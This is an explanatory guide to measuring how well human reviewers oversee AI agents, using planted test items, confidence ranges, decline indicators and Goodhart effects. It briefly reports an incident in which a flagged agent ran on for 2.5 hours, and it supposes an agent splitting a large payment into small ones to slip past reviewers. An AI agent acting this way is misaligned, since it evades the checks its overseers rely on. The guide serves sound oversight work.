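A team can measure oversight during daily work by planting test items with known faults among the real requests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites two industries in which American regulators require something similar. Airport screeners see fictitious weapons projected onto their live X-ray images, and medical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. The paper proposes using planted flaws to measure how well AI companies oversee their own agents. It reports finding no published test of this kind for the people who check what these companies' monitoring software flags.

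At the invoice desk, the test item could be a false invoice in a real supplier's name that lists a new bank account. It looks the same as any other request. If the reviewer approves it, the software blocks the payment and tells her it was a test. If she rejects it, the software tells her only after she has finished her usual response. The software must keep test items out of the accounts and the supplier's records.

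*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests testing with invented failures, outputs already known to be bad and replays of near misses. Past cases don't always have an obvious right answer, so it recommends that people first decide each one with plenty of time. The team then compares that answer with reviewers' decisions at their normal workload. If reviewers get 90% right with enough time and 70% on a busy shift, the problem is probably the workload rather than their knowledge.

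A rejection alone doesn't prove that the reviewer found the fault. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers had an hour to find 36 errors planted in a research paper written by an AI agent. They had to record where each error was and explain it. A payments reviewer could likewise choose a reason for each rejection from a short list. If she rejected a false invoice because it lacked an order number, the team wouldn't count that as catching the changed bank account. The team should also measure how often she rejects valid items.

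The results are less exact than they look. This table shows the range of true detection rates that fit each result at 95% confidence:

| Seeded items caught | Detection rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 65% to 83% |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 68% to 81% |

If a team catches 15 of 20 items in one month and 11 of 20 in the next, the drop could easily be due to chance. At one item per daily shift, collecting 200 would take more than six months.

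Planting more items would be faster, but it would make faults more common than they are in normal work. The lone reviewer of refunds makes 67 checks a shift. If 1% of those refunds are wrong, one seeded item raises the share of faults to about 2.5%, while ten raise it to 16%. People find more faults when faults are common, so heavy seeding would overstate her usual detection rate. A permanent low rate of seeding avoids most of this problem and may help keep her alert. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate real detection anyway, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

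An average catch rate can also hide poor results from the smallest team. Suppose three reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted items by day and a lone reviewer catches 5 of 10 at night. The combined rate of 83% looks acceptable, but the night rate is 50%, with a plausible range from 19% to 81%. The team should report each staffing mode separately and plant relatively more items at night, when it has the least data.

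Seeded items cover only failures that somebody has thought of. A reviewer who catches every changed bank account may still miss an agent that splits one large payment into several small ones. The random checks of full records partly address this, and any new kind of fault they reveal can become a seeded item.

### Signs of decline

Seeded results accumulate slowly, so a team also needs measures it can check every day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends most of the measures in the table.

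| Measure | Possible sign of decline | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each item | Falls | Easier items or a clearer screen |
| Share of items rejected or changed | Falls towards zero | The agent has improved |
| Questions passed to a specialist | Fall | Fewer unusual cases |
| Age of the oldest request | Rises | A single burst of work |
| Seeded items caught | Fall | Harder items, or chance |

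Each of these measures can mislead on its own, so the team should look for changes that occur together. If reviewers spend less time on each item and reject fewer of them, the agent may simply have improved. If they also catch fewer seeded items, they have probably become less careful. The team has reason to look at breaks if reviewers catch fewer seeded items in the last two hours of every shift, and at the workload if this happens only in the two-person mode.

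Response time is more useful when it is split into stages. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started to review it 3 minutes later. The run continued for another 2.5 hours before it was stopped. A dashboard that stopped timing when someone opened the alert would have shown a response time of 18 minutes. The invoice desk should measure the time until the agent has stopped or the bank has recalled the payment.

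Asking reviewers whether they are coping is worthwhile, but it can't replace these measures. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 people accepted plausible results without a thorough check and recognised this only when they looked back. In the main experiment, some participants misread evidence of a defect that was in front of them.

A small team can check whether reviewers understand their cases by picking one finished task a week and asking its reviewer to reconstruct it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests asking what happened, why, what evidence people used and where someone could have intervened. This may take 15 minutes and can reveal that a reviewer who made the right decision didn't understand the case.

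### When the measures become targets

Once reviewers' pay or reputation depends on a number, they have a reason to improve the number, whether or not their reviews get better. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Few researchers have studied it in teams that review AI agents, so the effects described here are likely but not proven.

Speed targets are the most obvious risk. Suppose, as in the earlier example of checking drafts, that a reviewer catches half the remaining errors every 3.5 minutes. At 12 reviews an hour, she spends 5 minutes on each and leaves 37% of the errors. At 20 an hour, she has 3 minutes and leaves 55%. The higher target could still make sense if the extra items would otherwise go out unchecked, but a manager who sees only the number of reviews can't tell whether it does. A reviewer can also meet the target by taking the easy items and leaving the difficult ones for a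 colleague.

Reviewers can game other targets too. If the company requires at least 5 minutes per item, they can open a request and do something else until the time is up. If it expects them to reject 3% of requests, they may reject sound ones at the end of a quiet week to reach the target. Seeded items are harder to game, but reviewers may learn that the test invoices always arrive at ten o'clock, or warn each other in a chat. The detection rate then rises because they have become better at recognising tests, while real frauds still get through.

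Tests can also slow the response to a real problem, because a reviewer who sees an unusually obvious fraud might assume that it is a seeded item. The software should therefore reveal a test only after she has responded in full, and the company should never excuse a skipped step, even if the item was a test.

Secret tests may also damage trust. When a night shift has only one reviewer, every result reflects that person's work, even if it is labeled a team average. A reviewer who expects punishment has reasons to hide mistakes, avoid asking for help, and stay logged in when she is too tired to work. Small teams most need to know about these problems, which dashboards won't record.

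Individual results are worth keeping, because people who expected only a team score checked less in the research on shared monitoring. It is better to tell reviewers that seeded items exist, roughly how often they appear and who can see the results. Each reviewer gets their own results privately, and the manager uses the combined figures to change the workload, the screen or the training. Ranking reviewers would be unfair, because chance could easily explain why one catches 8 of 10 items and another catches 5 of 10.

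The people who set the targets can test the arrangement on themselves. If reviewers catch too few seeded items in the two-person mode, the company should first run fewer agents or add a person, as the criteria agreed beforehand require. If it instead reminds reviewers to concentrate, it will probably get the same result next month, and they will have learned that the tests are used to judge them.
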